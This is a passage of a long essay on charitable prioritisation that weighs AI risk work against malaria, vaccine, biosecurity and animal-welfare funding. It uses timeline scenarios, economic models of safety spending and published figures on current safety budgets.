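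The donor guessed that AI makes short-term projects three or four times better relative to medium-term ones. In the table, the value of the bed nets relative to the vaccine rises by a similar factor when the median is 12 years away, and by a factor of almost nine when it is 6 years away. Either factor could reverse a close decision, but wouldn't be enough to reject a project that was twenty times better to begin with.

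The donor also suspected that some people just dislike projects that will probably achieve nothing. Avoiding such projects is different from maximising expected value, though it can feel much the same. Ord similarly told Wiblin that people imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but they could feel that way and still have made the right decision.

Moving all animal advocacy towards quick wins is also risky. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* calls this a reasonable response but the least promising one, because it lowers the chance that people will have abolished factory farming by the time AI arrives. If AI then makes existing practices permanent, whether factory farming has ended could matter far more than anything advocates achieve in the next few years. This argument also depends on r, since it assumes that ending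 factory farming earlier would have lasting effects.

### Saving resources until the effects are clear

In its 2025 article, Rethink Priorities found several problems with the argument that, if so many plans will become obsolete, a foundation should save its money until it can see what AI has done. Waiting nearly always brings better information, so the same reasoning could have justified delay at any time in the history of science. AI strengthens the argument only by making the future more uncertain. Some knowledge will also last, such as what causes a hen to suffer. And if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hinder it, in ways nobody can predict, these possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan as the best choice.

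Meanwhile, people with useful skills will leave. If the foundation stops funding its malaria team for six years and a fifth of the remaining members take other jobs each year, only about 26% of the team will remain when funding resumes. If the field closes altogether, nobody may be left who knows how to use AI's new abilities. For this reason, the March donor thought it could be worth keeping a small amount of money in wild animal research, even with only a 10% chance that its methods stay relevant for twenty years.

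Ord adds in *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty probably won't go away until transformative AI is nearly here. By then, people will have time only for the crudest responses, so a government that waits for certainty limits itself to the worst options.

The argument for waiting also applies to AI safety, because the systems studied today may be very unlike the ones that turn out to be dangerous. Some of the best-known supporters of AI safety apply the argument to AI philanthropy. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors should wait to spend most of their money until the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would solve the problem of hiring enough good people.

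They also give reasons to doubt the case for waiting. Other newly rich donors may crowd out those who wait, and people's values may change while they save. MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from experience step by step, which AI labour can't speed up. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give only about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, thinks the figure should be 30 to 50%. It imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all the relevant funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and the $10 billion will be only 1%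 of a trillion dollars in annual funding.

Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to that share, which is roughly what logarithmic returns imply. MacAskill could accept the assumption and still recommend waiting, but only if 1% of the spending during the intelligence explosion would do as much good as half of this year's. That seems possible if humanity makes its most important decisions then. But Manifund also argues that new organisations need years to work out what they are doing and earn trust, so even a donor who wants to spend most of the money later has to pay for some of them now. (Manifund distributes grants, so it has an obvious interest in people giving sooner.)

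Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his savings will be useless once AI has transformed the world. He would like to give the same amount every year until then, but he doesn't know how many years he has. Suppose a donor in this position sees a 50% chance that AI transforms the world within six years, with the same chance each year until it happens. If the donor gives away a ninth of the original fund each year, there is a 35% chance that the money runs out before the transformation and a 29% chance that at least two-thirds of the fund is left when it happens. Giving more each year increases the first risk and reduces the second.

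### Probability times leverage

A project may be very useful if AI arrives in 2028 and useless if it arrives in 2045, or the reverse. To compare such projects, a planner multiplies the probability of each scenario by the project's leverage, which is how much the effort would change the outcome in that scenario. The sum of these products is the project's expected value.

People concerned about AI often say they should concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that this reasoning leaves out how good the future would be if the work succeeded. It uses the earlier dV calculation with AI takeover as the catastrophe, but V, the value of a future without a takeover, now depends on when AI becomes able to do all AI research. Longer timelines give people more time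 to prepare for other dangers, but also make it more likely that an authoritarian government will control the technology.

Two people at Forethought estimated V by multiplying the chances of avoiding several ways of losing most of the future's value. These are the figures from one of them, all conditional on avoiding AI takeover and on success in the rows above:

| | Automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
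|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

(The note gives the last product as 0.14, but its factors multiply to 0.16.) The other estimator was far more pessimistic, with products of 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but both estimators' products were highest for 2035. By these estimates, preventing takeover is worth about 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, so reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

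Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that requirement. For funders, it prefers scenarios closer to 2035, because a donor could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at that rate it will be 2 to 6 times its present size in eight years. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to respond, and may have taken the best opportunities.

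Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045 when doing work that improves the future without reducing takeover risk, such as preventing coups. This work is useful only if AI doesn't take over, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. Forethought is unsure whether people could achieve more or less on those timelines, partly because today's AI safety researchers may have lost their influence over the leading companies by then.

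None of these recommendations deserves much weight yet. The two estimators said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They had expected longer timelines to look best until they considered how much more likely China was to lead. Forethought's comparison also leaves out the probabilities of the three scenarios, which a plan would need in addition to its recommendations on leverage.

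Leaving out that half can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a researcher can develop an emergency safety method that would do 100 units of good if AI arrives within five years and none if it arrives later. She could instead train people for a new research field, which would do 40 units of good if AI arrives later and none if it arrives sooner. She reasons that her work matters most if AI comes soon, so she should plan as if it will.

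| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Expected value of the emergency method | Expected value of the new field |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 34 |
| 30% | 30 | 28 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 |

Her reasoning leads to the same answer in every row, and in the first row she does less than half the good she could have done. The two projects are equally good when the probability of early arrival is about 29%. Planning for the more likely scenario would also be a mistake, because she should choose the emergency method even when the chance of early arrival is only 30%.

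Animal advocates can make either mistake. Some say they should plan for an ordinary future because they can't predict anything else. Others think an ordinary future would be so bad for animals that they should plan for AI to transform it. Both views are about how much good advocates could do in each future, and neither includes how likely that future is. Conrad puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25 to 60%, and thinks some neglected projects could do 10 to 100 times as much good as a typical grant if it comes soon. With a 25% chance and 10 times the good, such a project would be worth 2.5 typical grants in expectation, even if it achieved nothing when AI came later.

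Ord applied the same calculation to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but that this matters little if it would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternatives. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have results, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI. He thinks AI safety work that can start now has an extra advantage, because the field is more neglected today than it is likely to be later.

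He also thinks different people should prepare for different dates. A researcher with a method that companies could adopt this year has good reason to focus on early arrival, while a civil servant who could realistically be running a department in 2036 may do more good by staying in government.

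## Fields outside AI that affect how AI turns out

A civil servant running a department in 2036 might negotiate a treaty on AI without ever having done AI research. Yet the argument for moving everyone to AI assumes that only direct work, such as safety and alignment research, makes AI turn out better. If that assumption is false, the foundation could help with AI by funding other work.

### Knowledge, protection and cooperation

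Even if AI is aligned, somebody has to work out what its developers and users ought to intend. Rethink Priorities argued in its 2025 article that AI could go badly by making bad moral values permanent. To avoid this, people need a way to get AI to adopt the right values, which alignment researchers work on. They also need some idea of what those values are, or at least of what good moral reflection looks like. That is a job for moral philosophers, psychologists and, when the question is how to treat animals such as hens, people who study what animals feel.

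Findings from fields outside AI make no difference to AI until a developer uses them. If there is a 10% chance that developers use a finding about hens, and a 10% chance that using it changes what the AI does, the finding's expected benefit through AI is 1% of what it would be if both were certain.

Other fields limit the damage AI can do. Engineers who fix flaws in hospital and power station software leave fewer weaknesses for criminals to attack with AI, and better security at AI companies makes dangerous models harder to steal. Both help whether the AI is misaligned or someone is misusing it, though a superintelligence could probably find weaknesses the engineers missed.

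Experts in international relations and institutional design might help rival countries agree to slow AI development. Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its promise, and arms inspectors know more about verification than most computer scientists do. McAleese lists war among the things that could increase AI risk.

McAleese's figures also give a rough value for an agreement. He guessed in 2022 that each extra year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, and claimed only that this was probably within a factor of ten of the truth. Suppose $10 million spent on verification raises the chance of a one-year delay by 1 in 10,000. This would cut the expected risk (d) by one in a million, which is within the range given earlier for AI projects of that size. A delay also allows another year in which other disasters could happen, but on Ord's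 figures nuclear war, climate change and pandemics together add only about 0.035 percentage points of risk a year.

### Biological weapons

Clatterbuck's example of limits on biological materials is the clearest case of AI making another project more valuable. Suppose 1 in 100 would-be attackers knows how to make a pathogen and half of those can get the materials, so 0.5% succeed. Limits that halve access to materials cut the success rate by 0.25 percentage points. If AI raises the share who know how to 10 in 100, 5% succeed without the limits, and the same limits cut that rate by 2.5 points. They are then worth ten times as much (k is 10).

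One such material is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online. Suppliers can screen orders by checking for dangerous sequences and finding out who the customer is. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed experts and superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 46 experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if DNA screening was also compulsory and AI models had safeguards.

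In that scenario the measures remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year. At the baseline they could remove at most 0.3 points, so AI makes them at least 2.8 times as valuable. But the measures include safeguards on AI models, which are direct AI work. We can be sure that screening alone has become more valuable only if it accounts for more than about 35% of the reduction. That share is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the combined figure.

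AI may not be giving novices that ability yet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because everyone received the materials, the trial measured how many people would succeed if materials were no obstacle, which determines the value of limits on materials. It found no evidence that k was above 1 for novices in 2025.

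The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The risk would rise less than fivefold, presumably because their definition also covers laboratory accidents and some attackers already have the skills. They didn't expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

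Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Most of those in the 2025 survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI might also help skilled people more than novices. Anthropic found in 2026 that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise for a biological catastrophe when they used its model, and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable, and nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial with experts.

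AI could also make the limits less effective. Suppose four times as many attackers have the knowledge, but AI helps half of those whom screening would have caught to disguise their orders. Screening is then worth twice as much as before, not four times. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) therefore calls for screening that adapts as AI improves. *Building Barricades* (2026) recommends extending DNA screening and controls on chemical suppliers to cover toxins, after AI produced plausible designs for a few well-studied toxins in tests.

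The case for screening doesn't depend entirely on AI. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and points out that governments have recognised for decades that screening is needed. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly.

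This wide support makes the cause less neglected, so another $10 million may achieve less even as the work becomes more important. On 5 November 2026 the White House told scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, a rule that takes full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the rule doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and bills that could close the gap are still before Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

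*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites tests in which determined buyers could get hazardous sequences from suppliers that screened badly or not at all. Screening by nine suppliers in ten may stop a careless attacker, but a patient one will try the tenth. A foundation might therefore do the most good by getting the last few suppliers to screen properly.

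Screening could be an excellent way to save lives and still do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. In the scenario with AI-assisted novices, the two measures would cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year. But such an epidemic would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive. If one in 10,000 of them led to a permanent catastrophe, the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than one in a million a year.

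### Whether any project is neutral about AI

Some people argue that nobody who cares about the long-term future can be neutral about AI. One proponent starts from what longtermists, who believe that most moral value lies in the future, want. They want humanity to survive, and they want whatever they value, such as happiness or knowledge, to grow early and fast, because small differences in growth become enormous over time. A superintelligence might kill everyone, be misaligned but harmless, or be aligned and speed up that growth. The proponent concludes that most longtermists who put impact first should work on AI, and suggests in the comments that "most" means about 19 in 20.

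The trouble is that being affected by AI isn't the same as being able to affect it.

A commenter agreed that longtermists should do something that influences whether, when or how people build AGI, but thought the proponent too dismissive of other risks. Someone well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce existential risk more that way than by moving to AI, because a war could kill everyone first or change the conditions under which people build AGI. The proponent replied that nothing except AI was likely to kill everyone, since a population of about a thousand might be enough to recover. Another commenter pointed out that survival isn't enough if civilisation never recovers. If one collapse in ten were permanent, preventing a collapse would be worth a tenth as much as preventing extinction.

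The proponent may well be right that AI is the largest of these risks. That still doesn't show where the next researcher should go, as these invented figures illustrate:

| | Alignment research | Verification of AI agreements | Moral philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in AI risk from doubling the field (percentage points) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| People already in the field | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Cut in AI risk from one more person (percentage points) | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.000005 |

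Verification and moral philosophy both affect how AI turns out. One more person in verification does four times as much as one more alignment researcher, while one more moral philosopher does a two-hundredth as much. But the figure for philosophers is an average across a field where most people never think about AI. A philosopher who studies how an AI should act when its users disagree about ethics could easily do a thousand times as much as the average one, which would be more than the alignment researcher does. A person's abilities also matter, so an experienced diplomat who would be a mediocre programmer should probably remain a diplomat.

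The 19-in-20 figure also does not account for diminishing returns, since it is calculated as if the first few thousand people to move to AI would all be about equally useful.

### What counts as AI work

If the philosopher counts as an AI researcher, the premise that only AI work helps still holds, but it doesn't exclude much. The proponent's own list of AI careers includes psychology, evolutionary biology, politics, making a lot of money and writing fiction about AGI. Rethink Priorities noted that if the definition is wide enough to include animal advocacy, someone could accept the whole argument without moving any money away from animals.

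Whether only AI work improves how AI turns out depends on what counts as AI work. On a narrow definition, it means studying or regulating AI systems, and the premise is false if DNA screening or better diplomacy reduces the danger at all. On a broad definition, it means anything that improves how AI turns out. The premise is then true by definition, but it doesn't help a funder choose between alignment research, DNA screening and hen welfare. Even the malaria vaccine might qualify, since Rethink Priorities speculates that healthier and more prosperous countries would cope better with AI. The argument seems to support moving money only if people use the broad definition to defend the premise and then switch to the narrow one for the conclusion.

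The foundation can avoid this by dropping the label and estimating how much each project would reduce AI risk per dollar, then adding its other benefits. The vaccine could be worth funding for those other benefits, even though its effect on AI may be close to zero.

Broad definitions also make it easy to rationalise. A reader of the Rethink Priorities article worried that people would make small changes to what they were already doing and then call it useful for AI. The reader thought it would be surprising if short timelines left the list of top causes almost unchanged. Rethink Priorities replied that it hadn't ruled this out and had focused on the opposite mistake. It had argued in the article that some overlap was unsurprising, because preparing for one disaster often helps with another, but it hadn't claimed that these projects were the best ways to improve AI.

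The foundation can ask what the applicant would change if AI were the project's only purpose. A hen welfare campaign designed to influence AI would probably spend less time lobbying poultry companies and more time talking to the people who choose training data. If the applicant would change a lot, the foundation should value the present plan's effect on AI as a side benefit.

### Whether safety research can backfire

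Direct AI work may not help either. Safety research makes AI do what people want, which also makes it useful enough to sell. Companies couldn't sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby, so researchers who fix that fault bring the robot closer to release. That is good if the robot is then safe, but not if it has another fault that appears only in more powerful versions.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies release a very powerful AI, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is then 20%. Research that lowers the chance of catastrophe after release to 30% cuts the overall risk to 15%, provided the chance of release stays the same. If the research makes companies more confident and raises the chance of release to 60%, the overall risk falls only to 18%. If the chance of release rises above two-thirds, the overall risk is higher than it was before the research.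 Companies may well release too early, because they receive the profits but bear only part of the danger.

Whether safety work helps depends largely on how AI fails. If the danger falls steadily as researchers learn more, nearly all safety work helps. The charge that safety work can do harm is most convincing if AI seems safe until it suddenly fails, because partly successful work then prevents the small accidents that might have made companies stop.

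One reply is that if companies are going to release the AI anyway, D hardly changes and lowering r is pure gain. The benefit also depends on which research is funded. Companies have good reason to fix faults that embarrass them or hurt sales, so outside funding for that work may only replace theirs. They have much less reason to pay for theory that applies to everyone's future systems, so a foundation adds more by funding it. But such theory could do harm if it were the last thing a company needed to make a dangerous system profitable.

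Rethink Priorities notes that people worried about AI risk founded and funded companies that sped up AI. This is stronger evidence against starting AI companies than against studying alignment. Still, speeding up AI adds risk, by McAleese's figure one percentage point for each year sooner that superintelligence arrives. A project that cuts the risk by half a point therefore does no net good if it also brings superintelligence forward by six months.

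One defender of safety research argued that when its value is unclear, people should keep doing it, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter thought programmes were often harder to stop, since people whose salaries depend on a programme will resist closing it, especially if outsiders can't judge the work. That seems right, so the foundation should look for possible harm before it funds a new institute.

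If a safety project does more harm than good because it speeds up AI, even a vaccine that has lost nine-tenths of its value is a better use of the money. Speeding up AI would also reduce the vaccine's value further by leaving less time to use it. But this objection doesn't apply to all AI work. Someone who accepts it has a reason to fund verification or campaigns for a pause, both of which could slow AI down, before going back to funding work on malaria.

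## How much money and talent should move

Work on AI risk could be the best use of the foundation's $10 million without being the best use of everyone's money. Easy opportunities run out as a field gets more funding, so money should move into it only until the next dollar does no more good there than elsewhere.

The table gives invented values for each successive $100 million that the world spends on two fields.

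| | Good done in AI safety | Good done in vaccine research |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 120 | 48 |
| Second | 60 | 24 |
| Third | 40 | 16 |
| Fourth | 30 | 12 |
| Fifth | 24 | 10 |
| Sixth | 20 | 8 |
| Seventh | 17 | 7 |

AI safety does two and a half times as much good as vaccines at the same level of funding. But the first $100 million for vaccines does more good (48 units) than the third $100 million for AI safety (40 units). With $700 million to spend, the best plan gives $500 million to AI safety and $200 million to vaccines, for a total of 346 units. The last $100 million in each field then does 24 units of good, so moving more money between them gains nothing. Spending all $700 million on AI safety would do only 311 units of good.

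The returns in the table are roughly logarithmic. If that holds in general, we can also estimate how much money to move by comparing what the next dollar does in each field. Suppose AI safety receives $1 billion and another field $10 billion, and the next dollar does ten times as much good in AI safety. Money should then move until the next dollar does equal good in both fields, which happens when each has $5.5 billion. The tenfold advantage justifies moving $4.5 billion, which leaves the other field with more than half of its money.

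A grant of $10 million is too small to lower returns much, so a single foundation can sensibly give everything to the better field. But if all the large foundations do so in the same year, they may put too much money into it. Returns can also rise before they fall, because the first researchers in a new field build tools and train people, which makes later work easier.

### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

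*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), considers spending by society as a whole. It starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

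But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk. If the money would remove only a tenth of it, people should pay only $10,000. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing AI risk. The person maximises:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × L, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, and δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the main case. L is the value of the rest of the person's life if that doesn't happen, and β discounts L because it comes later. The person should keep spending to reduce the risk until the consumption given up with another dollar is worth as much as the added chance of survival.

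At that point, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low figures for the first two, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full model also needs a rule for how spending lowers risk. If people spend X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is:

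δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^X]

The starting risk δ₀ is 1% in the main case. Spending can remove at most half of this risk (φ = 0.5), and spending one year's GDP removes half of that removable part (ξ = 0.5). Spending a second year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains, so returns fall here too. Jones discounts the future by about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations.

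With these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year at current incomes. That buys a reduction in the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
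| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
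| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls if money is much less effective than in the main case, because it buys too little. It also falls if money is much more effective, because people need less of it.

### The assumption that carries the most weight

All of these cases call for more than 5% of GDP, which makes the result look sturdier than it is. According to Jones, the best amount is zero whenever the following product is below 1:

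ξ × T × (value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP)

T is the number of years until the danger arrives. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar spent on safety buys roughly three dollars' worth of extra life. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the right budget would be zero. The right budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%.

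To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations. When he raised the upper limit on the starting risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 13%. These averages depend on the ranges he chose, and he gives no evidence for the range of ξ. He drew it evenly from 0 to 99%, so in about nine out of ten simulations, spending a year's GDP would remove at least a tenth of the removable risk.

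Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, and the available figures are all judgements. Clatterbuck's range for the risk reduction from a $10 million project is one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Jones's main case implies a far smaller reduction, about one in 800 million for the first $10 million spent in an economy the size of the United States.

Some of that gap exists because Jones starts from a lower risk. The rest may be because his curve has the wrong shape for small budgets. The first few billion dollars might pay for excellent work, while the next trillion might achieve almost nothing because there is no way to spend it. If so, the world should spend far more on AI safety than it does now, but nowhere near 15.8% of GDP.

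Effectiveness matters less to someone who thinks the risk is large. If the starting risk is 10%, removing half of it is worth 6 years of GDP instead of 0.6, and some spending is worthwhile as long as a year's GDP would remove about 2% of the removable risk.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Jones assumes people will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether to build it. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and the economy grows by 30% a year, but there is some chance the AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately.

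If W₀ is the total discounted well-being in the first future and W₁ the total in the second when nothing goes wrong, the planner is indifferent between them when the chance of extinction equals 1 − W₀/W₁. In the paper's baseline this is 0.28%, so the planner should refuse anything riskier. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept the second future only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

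The tolerable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion. The baseline value is 1.5, which means satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. At 1 there is no ceiling, and the tolerable risk rises to 45%. At 2 the tolerable risk falls to about 0.001%.

It also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling on satisfaction. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone who consumes $47,000 a year would then need only a dollar a year to survive. People at that level already have 99.5% of the possible satisfaction, so even enormous wealth is worth hardly any risk. If they started at 50 times subsistence, which is easier to believe, the same formula would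 give a tolerable risk of about 9%. A planner who put the risk at 5%, the median answer of surveyed AI researchers, would refuse the gamble if people started at 47,000 times subsistence but take it if they started at 50 times.

Growiec and Prettner's other main result is less sensitive to this change. With a risk aversion of 1, they calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Starting at 50 times subsistence lowers this only to about 75%. These figures are the most people should give up to eliminate the risk entirely, which no one can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but to work out how much to spend, they would need an estimate of how effective the spending would be, which both they and Jones lack.

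### Where the money would come from

In both models, money for AI safety comes out of consumption, so they imply that people should spend less on things like cars and holidays and more on safety research. Neither model includes malaria research, for example, so neither implies that a malaria laboratory should close.

The difference matters because society may be spending too little on both fields. In Jones's main case, the first dollar of safety spending buys about three dollars' worth of extra life. If the next dollar of vaccine research bought five dollars' worth, both fields should grow at the expense of consumption, and moving money from vaccines to AI safety would do harm. If it bought only two dollars' worth, moving money from vaccines to safety would help, but moving it from consumption to safety would help more. A government could shift money from consumption through taxes, and Jones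 asks whether it should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. The foundation has a fixed budget and can't raise taxes, so it still has to compare the two fields.

AI development is another possible source. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. At first they get 45%, 5% and 50%. The company is 18 months away from AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe on the way is 75%. (Gan takes the last two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates.)

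Suppose a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would receive in that period. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety at a constant rate, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and then tapers off, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss to customers. Starting high works better because early safety knowledge protects people for longer and customers lose less while the models are weaker. If the original risk is 25%, the tapering approach lowers it to 14%.

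Taking computing power from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available once that research is finished. In Gan's main case, this means less is lost by taking the computing power from customers. The reverse is true if capability research uses more than 64% of computing power, because slowing it slightly then adds little delay. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that such a company should trim capability research. The 73% includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

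Gan's estimate of what safety research achieves is also an assumption. He fits it to the judgement that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. His ranking of the two sources is more useful here, because a company that moves chips from training its next model to safety research takes nothing directly from medicine or mathematics. If the resources come from customers instead, some of those customers will be vaccine researchers who use the company's models.

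### Current spending and staff

Nobody keeps a single set of accounts for AI safety, so the figures below come from very different counts. Growiec and Prettner rely on early estimates by Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours. McAleese made a newer count of people in 2025. Anthropic published detailed accounts when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the computing bill, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives the company's estimate of safety's share. The malaria figures are from the World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2023*.

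| | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AI alignment, 2022 | About 400 | Hilton's worldwide estimate |
| People working on AI safety, 2025 | About 1,100 full-time equivalents | McAleese's tally of organisations, including policy work |
| Spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk, 2020 | About $50 million | Hilton's worldwide estimate |
| Anthropic's spending on computing, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company accounts |
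| Part of that for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate, which leaves out paying and free users |
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research computing | 6% | Company's labels for one week in July 2026 |
| Malaria research, 2022 | $603 million | Worldwide survey of funders |
| Malaria prevention and treatment, 2022 | $4.1 billion | Government and donor spending |

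Growiec and Prettner use the oldest of these figures, from 2020, to show how little the world spends on AI safety. Manifund gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's relevant funding, which implies a total of about $2 billion, or 40 times the 2020 figure. The two figures may not cover the same work. But if spending has grown fortyfold and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar achieves only a fortieth as much as it would have in 2020, unless the problem has become more urgent or easier to work on. Anyone who still uses the 2020 figure could therefore be greatly overstating the case for moving money to AI safety.

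Company spending makes the total larger. If the week in July was typical, Anthropic spent about $350 million on computing power for safety in six months, which is 6% of the $5.93 billion. At that rate, it would spend more on computing for safety in a year than the world spent on malaria research in 2022. The $350 million is a rough upper guess, because the $5.93 billion includes internal work that isn't research. Anthropic doesn't disclose its total spending on safety, and it tells investors that the returns are unclear.

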